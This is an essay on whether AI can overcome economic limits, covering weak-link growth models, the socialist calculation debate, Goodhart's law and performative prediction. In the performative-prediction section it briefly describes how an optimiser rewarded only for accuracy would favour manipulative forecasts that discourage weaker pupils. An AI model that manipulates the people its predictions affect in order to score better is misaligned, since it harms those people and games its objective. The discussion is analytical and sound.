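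They then imagine that in 1950 firms had stopped giving machines new tasks, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. At least 87% of the TFP growth since then would have disappeared. Machines would have become so good at their third of the tasks that the output of those tasks would have been nearly free, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Further improvements to those machines would have added almost nothing. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57% of later TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers.

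If this is right, growth has depended much more on extending machines to new tasks than on improving them at old ones. The finding counts against predicting rapid growth from an AI system's skill at mathematics or code, but it is encouraging for people who expect such growth from AI that can learn almost any job.

The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. In the March draft, halving the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported cuts the minimum lead of machines over people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and allows a baseline as high as 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth. The draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case. The result is less sensitive to σ. Even at σ = 0.1, freezing automation would have eliminated at least 57% of TFP growth.

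An error of that size is quite possible. For the car industry, the instructions suggest factory management as one of the tasks, and no archive records what percentage of management a machine did in 1957. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work, because each entry counts equally. The freezing exercise also assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines at the same pace without new uses to aim at. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. So the claim that automation drove much of modern growth looks sound, but the exact percentage does not deserve much weight.

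### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which automation leads to more automation. Part of the economy's output funds research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output further. They assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year.

In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate of the past 70 years, and annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 percentage points a year, compared with 3.6 points in the first simulation. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

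Infinite income is a mathematical result that could not happen in reality. In this simulation, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the doublings converge on a single date. The equations would stop describing any real economy long before then. The 2060 date is also a weak forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the normal American rate, so the real economy was behind this path from the start.

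The simulation results have changed with each version. In the slow simulation, income in 2060 was 19% above its old trend in the January draft, 13% in the March draft, and about 15% in slides that Jones presented in May 2026. In the fast simulation, growth in 2040 is now 13% a year, up from just under 10%. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) quotes the same 13% growth rate and a σ of 0.2, lower than the 0.3 in the March draft.

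A single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, decides where growth ends up if the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Φ measures how strongly an increase in output feeds back into further increases. Above 1, growth eventually explodes. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate. They give a rule of thumb for estimating it from data:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / current growth of total output

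For the slow simulation this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or roughly 1. For the fast one, with an automation rate of about 4%, it is roughly 2. The slow simulation's more exact value is 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get close to that rate.

Because Φ is so close to 1, the model's long-run outcome is fragile. In the January draft, the main scenario had a Φ above 1 and ended in explosive growth. In the March draft, Φ was below 1 and the explosion did not occur. If σ is set to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the rule of thumb gives a Φ of 1.3 and the explosion returns. Projected income in 2060 hardly changed between the drafts, however, so the model's projections for the next forty years are much steadier than those for where growth finally leads, as long as its assumed pace of automation is right.

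### Where the estimates of σ come from

Jones and Tonetti infer the elasticity between tasks from estimates of a related number, the ease with which firms replace labour with capital such as machines and buildings. They cite a survey of such estimates in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put the number between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young puts it at around 0.4 to 0.5.

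These figures should be upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms buy more equipment for tasks that machines already do, and they also give machines some new tasks. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour include both responses, while σ includes only the first, because it is defined for a fixed division of tasks between workers and machines.

If cognitive work became infinitely productive, output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3, 50% at σ = 0.5 and about 160% at σ = 0.7. All three studies point to a value below 1, so the evidence that weak links exist is fairly good. The evidence on how much they limit output is much poorer, and the size of that limit determines whether the gain amounts to a good decade of growth or transforms the economy.

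Computers provide another check on whether σ is below 1. If it is, a technology that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of income, even as people use far more of it. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that weak links elsewhere limit what abundant computing can contribute.

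The fall in capital's share fits their view, but the statistics date from 2024 and do not include the enormous spending on AI data centres since then. A rise now would not refute their view either. In their model, capital's share rises when machines take on new tasks and falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger. In the related model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, the effect of new tasks is stronger, and capital's share grows even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

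It is harder to know whether these estimates would still hold if work were thoroughly reorganised. They are based on how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and prices, mostly within familiar ways of working. The AI calculations apply them to a case where a third of the economy's work becomes free. Firms facing a change that large would redesign products to avoid the expensive steps. Email, for example, did away with stamping, sorting and carrying letters without anyone building a machine for each job.

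The model can treat email as a new procedure for an old task, sending a message. Whether a task looks essential then depends on how broadly it is defined. If carrying a letter counts as a separate task, it looks essential until people stop doing it. ChatGPT's lists omit tasks that firms found a way to drop, because Jones and Tonetti's instructions allow only tasks that the industry performed in 1950 and still performs today. This selection makes the listed tasks look indispensable, so a σ of 0.3 is probably too low for forecasts that run over several decades.

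Reorganisation can also create weak links. Computer repair did not exist as a task in 1900, but an office now stops work when its network fails. In a model where every task is essential, adding a new one can lower output. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which new goods need new tasks and found many of the same predictions, but they left it for later research.

### The last few per cent

In 2016 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and each task makes the others more valuable. Automating three quarters of a job can therefore raise the pay of the people who do the remaining quarter. Automating the whole job lowers their pay, which Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers. Demand for scans has also grown, so radiologists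 are not a clean test of this explanation.

The same is true of the whole economy in the model. At σ = 0.3, making 95% of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by 3.6. At 99% the multiple is 7.2, and at 99.9% it is about 19. If people always do the remaining tasks, those tasks limit output, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes.

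Jones and Tonetti simulate three possible futures without claiming to know which will happen. In the first, about 3% of tasks always need people. In the second, that share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third, machines take over every task by some date. Data on the rise from 33% to 81% cannot be used to tell which is right, and they chose the values to illustrate the possibilities. The choice of future makes no visible difference for about 75 years in the slow simulation, but it matters within a few decades in the fast one.

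They suggest that people will probably do some kinds of work for decades yet, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks differ greatly in how much they could limit the rest of the economy. New buildings need wiring, so if only people could do it, it would hold back the construction of factories, data centres and homes. Professional sport needs people because spectators want to watch people, but work of that kind can take up a growing share of spending without slowing the production of anything else. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are essential to growth.

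The scenarios of explosive growth come from a model in which only labour stays scarce, because firms can keep building machines without running short of anything else. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If machines did take over every human task, energy, land or minerals might become the new weak links, and the model does not estimate how soon they would limit output.

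The more immediate difficulty is the pace of automation. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the share left to people would take more than a century to fall from 19% to 3%. It would take about 44 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, and nine years at 20%. The simulations let the pace rise as research improves, but they start from one of the two historical rates, 1.7% or 4.2%, and both describe machines that engineers had to design for one job at a time. Jones and Tonetti have not simulated an AI that could learn most of the remaining jobs within a few years of one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with a rival model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

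## The view that no optimiser can gather the knowledge it needs

Weak links would hold an economy back even if everyone knew the best thing to do. Another argument is that an optimiser in charge of an economy, whether a ministry or a machine, could never collect the facts it needed to work out what was best. Economists developed this argument in the socialist calculation debate. The debate began in Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath claimed that wartime planning had shown that a government could run a whole economy, perhaps even without money.

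### Mises on prices

Ludwig von Mises, another Viennese economist, disagreed. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he accepted that a socialist government could decide which consumer goods it wanted. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and officials can choose between more wine and more oil. But Mises thought they would fail at deciding how to produce these goods, because that requires valuing land, steel and machines.

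His example is a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use iron, coal, machinery and labour that could have gone elsewhere. In a market economy, the builder adds up these costs in money, and the price of iron reflects what other buyers would have paid for it. If the state owns all the iron, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price. Officials can count the tonnes of iron and the hours of work, but they have no common unit for adding them up and comparing them with the savings.

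Mises accepted that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without such calculations by repeating what it did before. He also accepted that large companies keep separate accounts for each division, but argued that they can do so only because markets outside the company supply the prices. He thought state-run railways and waterworks survived in the same way, because private businesses surrounded them.

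### Lange's planning board

Earlier economists had shown that a set of simultaneous equations could describe the right prices for a socialist economy. According to the Polish economist Oskar Lange, his opponents had then resorted to arguing that nobody could solve so many equations. Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, without private owners of industry. Suppose the board prices iron at 50 a tonne, and managers order 120 tonnes while the mills offer 100. The board raises the price, perhaps to 55, and compares orders with supply again. If iron piles up unsold, it lowers the price.

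Three decades later, Lange (1967), in *The Computer and the Market*, wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and get the answer in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics. But he conceded that some economies might have too many goods for any computer, and that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, which creates new wants. People did not want television sets until there was a television industry. Lange had also assumed that trial and error would eventually reach the right prices, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed simple model economies in which prices cycle forever instead.

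### Hayek's answer

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that solving the equations was easier than getting the information they required. Someone who already knew everyone's wants and all the available means of meeting them would have only a problem of logic left to solve, but nobody has that information. An economy depends heavily on knowledge of a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to leave half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.

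Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, and that they can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. The price rises, and firms all over the world use less tin without knowing why it rose. Some of them switch to other metals, whose prices then rise too, so the users of those metals also economise. Hayek did not claim that these adjustments are perfect. His argument, like Mises's, depends on the economy changing, since a plan for an economy that stood still would need little new information.

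### Three claims that people often merge

People who cite this debate often conflate three claims. The first is that an economy produces too much data for anyone to process. The second is that the data is scattered among millions of people, who could not write all of it down. The third is that some of the data does not exist until people trade with something of their own at stake.

The hospital planner would face all three problems. There are tens of thousands of supplies to order, the night nurses have know-how that isn't written down, and a nurse in another town may not know what salary would persuade her to move until she has a real offer. Huerta de Soto's *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) makes the strongest form of this last point, arguing that the information that coordinates a society cannot arise without private ownership and the freedom to start a business.

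More computing power directly addresses only the claim that there are too many data. Someone or something must still record scattered knowledge, and knowledge that arises through trade requires either actual trade or a very good prediction of what people would do. Surveys are an imperfect substitute. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they did pay across 28 studies, and the typical stated figure was 35% too high. A planner could correct for a constant error, but the error varied widely.

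### How long a plan would take to compute

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out a computational version of the argument in an essay about *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists. One of the novel's characters is Leonid Kantorovich, who helped to invent linear programming. This is a method of finding the quantities that give the highest weighted total of outputs without breaking any of a list of limits, such as the steel or labour available. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, gives the number of steps that the best general methods of the time needed as proportional to:

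(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is how far the plan may be from the best one. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. The time grows roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve an optimisation problem with that many variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounds down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables. Solving time grows faster than the number of variables, so computing one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

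That estimate is much too pessimistic, because the formula describes the hardest possible problems. For 12 million variables it gives about 6 × 10²⁴ steps, which would take a 2012 desktop computer well over a million years instead of a few minutes. The large problems that people actually solve are far easier because they are sparse, meaning that most products depend directly on only a few others. Shalizi asks whether economic problems might have helpful structure, but mainly considers whether they split into separate parts. They do not, because all production draws on the same pool of workers, but a connected problem can still be sparse.

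Hardware has improved too. A large AI data centre can do more than a million times as much arithmetic per second as a 2012 desktop. If the work divided perfectly among its chips, which it would not, the thousand years would shrink to about nine hours. A plan that also distinguished goods by date and quality would be harder to compute. Fixed costs would add further difficulty. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns much the same fuel half empty as full. No general method solves such problems quickly, although airlines use software that finds good schedules. Still, the number of goods is now the weakest of the three reasons for thinking that planning must fail.

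Linear programming is also a partial answer to Mises's argument. Its solution gives every scarce input a shadow price, which is how much more the plan could achieve with one extra unit of that input. Planners can therefore put a value on iron that nobody has bought or sold, if they have accurate figures and know what the plan is meant to achieve.

### People do not share one objective

Before computing anything, planners have to decide how many towels they would give up for one more nappy, and make the same choice for every other pair of goods. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies for every towel, and maximising output in those proportions. As Shalizi points out, someone still has to choose the proportions. Planners of a whole economy can't aim for profit as a firm does, because they would be setting the prices that determine it.

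Shalizi sees no good way for citizens to make these choices together. If they voted on a summary of the plan, officials would still have to fill in millions of details, which also involve values. A dictator would not have preferences about millions of goods either. AI could partly help by interviewing every citizen and estimating what each one wants. But it would still have to weigh one person's wants against another's, and no amount of computing settles how to do that.

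Shalizi thinks markets do not avoid the problem. They weigh people's wants by how much money people have, which is also a choice of values, and one he considers ugly. But markets let buyers correct producers' mistakes day by day, and he knows of no other system that does this as well.

### How hard it is to find market prices

Planners could follow Lange, compute only the prices, and leave firms to trade, but this can be harder than computing a plan. Fast methods exist if consumers are always willing to swap one good for another at a fixed rate. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved that the problem becomes PPAD-complete with slightly more realistic preferences, under which the value of an extra unit of a good falls in steps as people get more of it. PPAD problems always have a solution, but every known general method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of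 the problem. Chen, Dimitris Paparas and Mihalis Yannakakis later found the same difficulty when consumers' elasticity of substitution between goods is constant and below 1/2. Fast methods work when it is 1/2 or above.

These results are limited evidence about real economies, because they concern the worst case and their proofs use artificial markets designed to contain a hard puzzle. They also rest on the unproven assumption that PPAD-complete problems have no fast solution. It has been proved only that a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

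If the hardness results applied to real economies, they would count against markets too. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." Real traders presumably settle for prices that fall short of the ideal, and a planner could do the same. Shalizi reports a finding by Robert Axtell that people trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium fairly quickly, though which one they reach depends on who trades with whom first. So the hardness results do little to show that markets beat planners, and Hayek's argument does not depend on them.

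### Simplified maps and a German forest

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argues that governments can manage only what they can measure, so they draw simplified maps of society and then reshape society to fit the maps. The maps leave out what Scott calls *metis*, the practical know-how that people gain from long experience of one place.

Scott opens with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century, where officials wanted to know how much revenue their timber would bring in each year. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into every tree, and Beckmann counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size stood in the plot. Foresters used such counts to draw up tables of how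 much wood a standard tree would yield at each age.

The foresters then made the forest resemble the tables by clearing the old mixed woodland and its undergrowth and planting Norway spruce in straight rows, all of the same age. Villagers lost the forest's grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the tables. The first crop of spruce, which took about 80 years to mature, grew extremely well. The second grew much worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20–30%. The first crop had drawn on rich soil built up by the old forest, and the spruce did not replenish it. Later foresters put up nest boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

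Better calculations with the timber tables could not have revealed the mistake, because the tables contained nothing about the soil. But the case only partly supports the view that locals know best, since nobody had grown two generations of spruce this way before and the villagers could hardly have predicted the result. Scott also thinks large companies simplify the world just as ruthlessly as states do, so the case is not a simple contrast between states and markets.

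### Planning that seems to work

The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott think that modern computers have made a planned economy feasible. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) proposes valuing each product by the labour it takes, including the labour in its parts and materials. Planners would then respond to shoppers' choices by making more of any product that sells for more than its labour value and less of any that sells for less. The calculation is manageable because the table of who supplies whom is mostly empty.

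Mises had already objected to counting labour alone. In his example, one product takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, while another takes nine hours and one unit. Each unit of the material takes an hour to extract, so both products take ten hours in total, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Linear programming can fix this by giving the material a shadow price. The scheme has a bigger problem with new products. Shoppers can show what they think of goods already on sale, but nobody in the scheme risks their own money on a machine that the planners expect to fail. A public fund for risky projects might partly solve this.

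Other defenders of planning point to large companies. Shalizi borrows a thought experiment from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks at Earth through a telescope that shows organisations in green and market transactions in red. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers give instructions instead of naming prices. Planning clearly can work on a very large scale. But Mises would have pointed out that Walmart's planners know what shelf space, lorry drivers and tinned soup cost elsewhere. They also have one fairly clear objective. Their success is therefore weak evidence that planning would work in an economy with no outside prices to copy.

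### Whether AI can record what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can make much scattered knowledge portable. AI reads old paper records, learns experts' habits from transcripts of their work, and finds patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers love peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from the company's sales data.

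They put the argument into a model of a firm with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has good reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with the chain. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the model shows that the firm does better when she owns the café. Once AI can pass that knowledge on, central ownership is sure to be better if:

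λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is how many of them headquarters can keep track of. λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of the effort's ordinary value that a manager could get alone. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must reach 6.2 if headquarters can follow only two cafés, but only 1.24 if AI lets it follow all ten.

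The model shows what would follow if AI made local knowledge portable, but not how much of that knowledge AI can capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops that in the 1980s used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also note that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples show that information technology can centralise decisions, but most of them date from before modern AI, and a cookie shop is an easy business to centralise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations and in reading other people's faces and voices, though they expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

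Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same logic can work in reverse. In a franchise, the manual spells out much of what local staff do, while the head office's skills in marketing and supply chains are harder to copy. If AI made those skills portable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb is also wary of drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of one firm. The reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, because recorded knowledge is easier to move and who gains from it depends on who lacked it before.

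Recorded knowledge also goes out of date, so someone has to keep learning. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people who get sufficiently accurate advice from AI may put so little effort into learning that their shared general knowledge eventually disappears. This is a theoretical possibility, and it depends on people easily giving up that effort. The loss would matter less if AI systems could do the learning themselves.

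### AI as another way of simplifying society

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare AI to markets and bureaucracies. All three turn a complicated world into summaries that people can use, and every summary leaves something out. In 19th-century Chicago, for example, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not need to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners then blended good wheat with worse wheat until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

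Farrell and Shalizi concede that knowledge can be scattered without being out of reach. A government may have relevant papers in a Nebraska field office, statistics in Florida and national data near Washington, without anyone being able to combine them. They think language models can do a remarkable amount to help. But they expect the result to have its own blind spots, because developers train models to do well on average, even if they do somewhat worse on unusual cases. An algorithm may confidently misclassify a case that the rules do not fit, whereas an official may learn from it.

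Their other objection is that much of governing consists of choosing between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. American relief officials in the 1930s had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and those that would help the unemployed immediately. They could not settle that choice by calculation, just as the hospital could not with its competing aims.

The point about conflicting aims holds however capable AI becomes, but the point about unusual cases is less secure. A better model can improve on common and rare cases at the same time, and the fair comparison is between what it misses and what officials overlook today. Some of the essay's evidence comes from fixed classifiers, which are very different from an AI agent that can read a whole file and ask questions. The essay gives good reasons to expect AI to make mistakes of its own, but no reason to expect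 it to make more mistakes than people do.

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that Lange confused computation, which is processing data, with economic calculation, which is judging what to give up for what. People make that judgement according to what they care about. Data are a partial record of such judgements after people have acted on them, so even a perfect record would not include the judgements they have yet to make. A machine pursues an outcome only because someone has told it to. On this view, AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input.

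This is the claim about knowledge that arises through trade, and it is the hardest of the three for AI to overcome. But the human input Kiesling requires could be quite small. AI systems could run the firms, set the wages and design the products, while people supplied their judgements mainly by deciding what to buy and invest in. Such an economy would still have prices, competitors and bankruptcies. It would meet Hayek's requirements better than any planning board, and his argument does not imply that it would grow slowly.

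## How people's responses defeat targets and predictions

Even an optimiser with all the knowledge Hayek thought was out of reach could fail, because acting on that knowledge would make some of it false. Delivery drivers, unlike their vans, may behave differently depending on the route the software picks. If the firm starts paying a bonus for parcels delivered per hour, some drivers will work faster and others will stop waiting for customers to come to the door.

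### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Part of the law is pure statistics and would hold even if nobody reacted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

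M = G + ξ

G is the true value of an option, M is its measured value, and ξ is an error unrelated to G. Suppose a ministry wants to expand the country's best hospital and ranks hospitals by a survival score, with the average hospital at zero. If true quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same variance, a hospital that scores 4 has an expected true quality of 2. Quality and error contribute equally to high scores on average, so each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. More generally, for normal distributions, each extra point brings:

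variance of G / (variance of G + variance of ξ)

Selecting on a noisy measure works, but less well than selecting on true quality. In true quality, the best of 1,000 hospitals would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the hospital with the highest score would be about 2.3 above.

The result changes if a few errors are enormous, perhaps because a clerk misplaced a decimal point. Suppose quality is still normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, but the probability density of an error falls with the fourth power of its size. For very high scores, the expected quality is then roughly 4 divided by the score.

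| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

In this example, quality almost never reaches 10 but errors occasionally do, so a score of 40 is nearly always the result of an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it does harm, as in the last column. They suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, picking only from the top 14% of options or fewer can be counterproductive, even if the measure and value have a correlation of 0.99.

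Extreme values can also help the optimiser. A few start-ups become thousands of times more valuable than the typical one. If errors in judging start-ups are much less extreme, a very high score mostly reflects real value.

People's reactions add to the error. If gaming triples the variance of the error in the normal example, each extra point of score brings only a quarter of a point of quality. Something similar happened in the early 2000s, when the government told English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described a suspicious cluster of recorded times just under eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times. The target did make many ambulances faster, but the records exaggerated the improvement.

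### Rules that fail once a government relies on them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of the models that governments used to plan economic policy. Economists estimated these models from people's past behaviour, which depended partly on the policies of the time. A new policy would change that behaviour, so the old estimates could not predict the policy's effects.

The classic example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. A simple version is:

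unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. While people expect inflation of 2%, years with higher inflation have lower unemployment, because prices rise faster than the wages that workers have already agreed. A government that studies these years might conclude that 6% inflation will hold unemployment at 3%. It will at first. But workers come to expect 6% and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

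Unemployment still settles at a stable 5% once people correctly expect inflation, whatever its rate. But the government can't achieve the combination of inflation and unemployment that its data suggested was possible. Economists responded by building rational-expectations models, in which, as the economist Herschel Grossman explains, people take account of the processes that actually determine inflation or taxes.

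Some economists doubt that the Lucas critique explains much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. It also applies only where behaviour depends on the policy. A hospital can rely on old data about how fast bones heal, because government announcements do not change the rate of healing.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts, like policies, can change what happens. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant may not repay a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

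The simplest mathematical example from Perdomo and colleagues is a biased coin, which can be adapted to a school. Suppose that, without any forecasts, 70% of one group of pupils would pass an exam and 30% of another would. Teachers give more encouragement to pupils they expect to pass, so the true pass rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points that a forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points below. A forecast of 70% for the first group produces a pass rate of 74%. If the forecaster then predicts 74%, the rate becomes 74.8%, and after a few more rounds it settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because the forecast is the best one for the results it produces.

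Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people respond to it. Suppose a traffic app's users all avoid a road if the app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and all take it otherwise. The road will then be clear whenever the app predicts a jam, and jammed whenever it predicts a clear road. Retraining the app on the latest traffic only makes it alternate between the two errors.

The app fails because a tiny change in the forecast moves every driver at once. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists if behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, the possible models lie within a bounded range, and the penalty for errors is continuous and convex (bowl-shaped). Repeated retraining is sure to reach one under a stricter condition:

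ε < γ/β

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, where ε is how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the model, β limits how abruptly the penalty's slope can change, and γ is how sharply the penalty curves. In the school example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time.

A stable point can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error. The most accurate forecast, by the usual squared-error measure, can also be manipulative. In the school example, this forecast is a pass rate of about 83% for the stronger group and 17% for the weaker one, though issuing it would lead to actual rates of about 77% and 23%. The exaggeration adds some error, but it reduces the total by making the pupils' results more predictable. Rewarding an optimiser only for accuracy would therefore favour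 forecasts that discourage the weaker pupils.

### Optimisers against optimisers

Pupils and drivers respond to an optimiser without trying to beat it, but the other side in a lawsuit is also trying to win. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how better tools affect such disputes. Two sides spend x and y to win a prize worth V, and the first side's chance of winning is x/(x + y). Each does best by spending V/4, so in a dispute over £1 million they spend £250,000 each and have even chances.

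If AI makes the first side's spending three times as effective, its chance of winning rises to 75%, and each side now spends £187,500. Once the other side has the same AI, the chances are even again and both go back to spending £250,000, so neither is better off than before, even though their arguments are three times as good.

This has already happened in financial trading. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price gaps between two investments, one traded in Chicago and one in New York, that follow the same index of American shares. A trader can profit from a gap by buying the cheaper investment and selling the other before anyone else does. Firms spent a lot of money on faster equipment to beat one another to these profits, and the typical gap shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed.

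These contests can benefit other people. Faster trading may keep prices more accurate, an advertisement can tell someone about a product they want, and better legal arguments may help a judge reach the right decision. But if two drinks companies use AI to win each other's customers, total drink sales may barely change. So AI's success within each company is a poor guide to what AI adds to the economy.

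### What is hard to predict even if nobody responds

Some systems would be hard to predict even if nobody knew about the forecast. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If an error doubles every day, then after about 20 days an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the thing being predicted. Forecasting 40 days ahead would require measurements a million times more precise.

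Weather is the standard example of chaos. *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor*, a short blog post, cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1960s estimate that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. It adds that politics, organisations and financial markets have similarly chaotic elements. That is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how fast errors grow in these systems, so it can't establish a limit like the two-week one for them. Chaos also leaves averages predictable. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

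The evidence about individual lives is better. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which ran in 2017. Researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables about each from the child's birth to age nine. Contestants also received the age-15 results for half the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on families from the other half. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

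The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games until his mother put a stop to it. The prediction could not have taken this into account because it used data from before he was nine.

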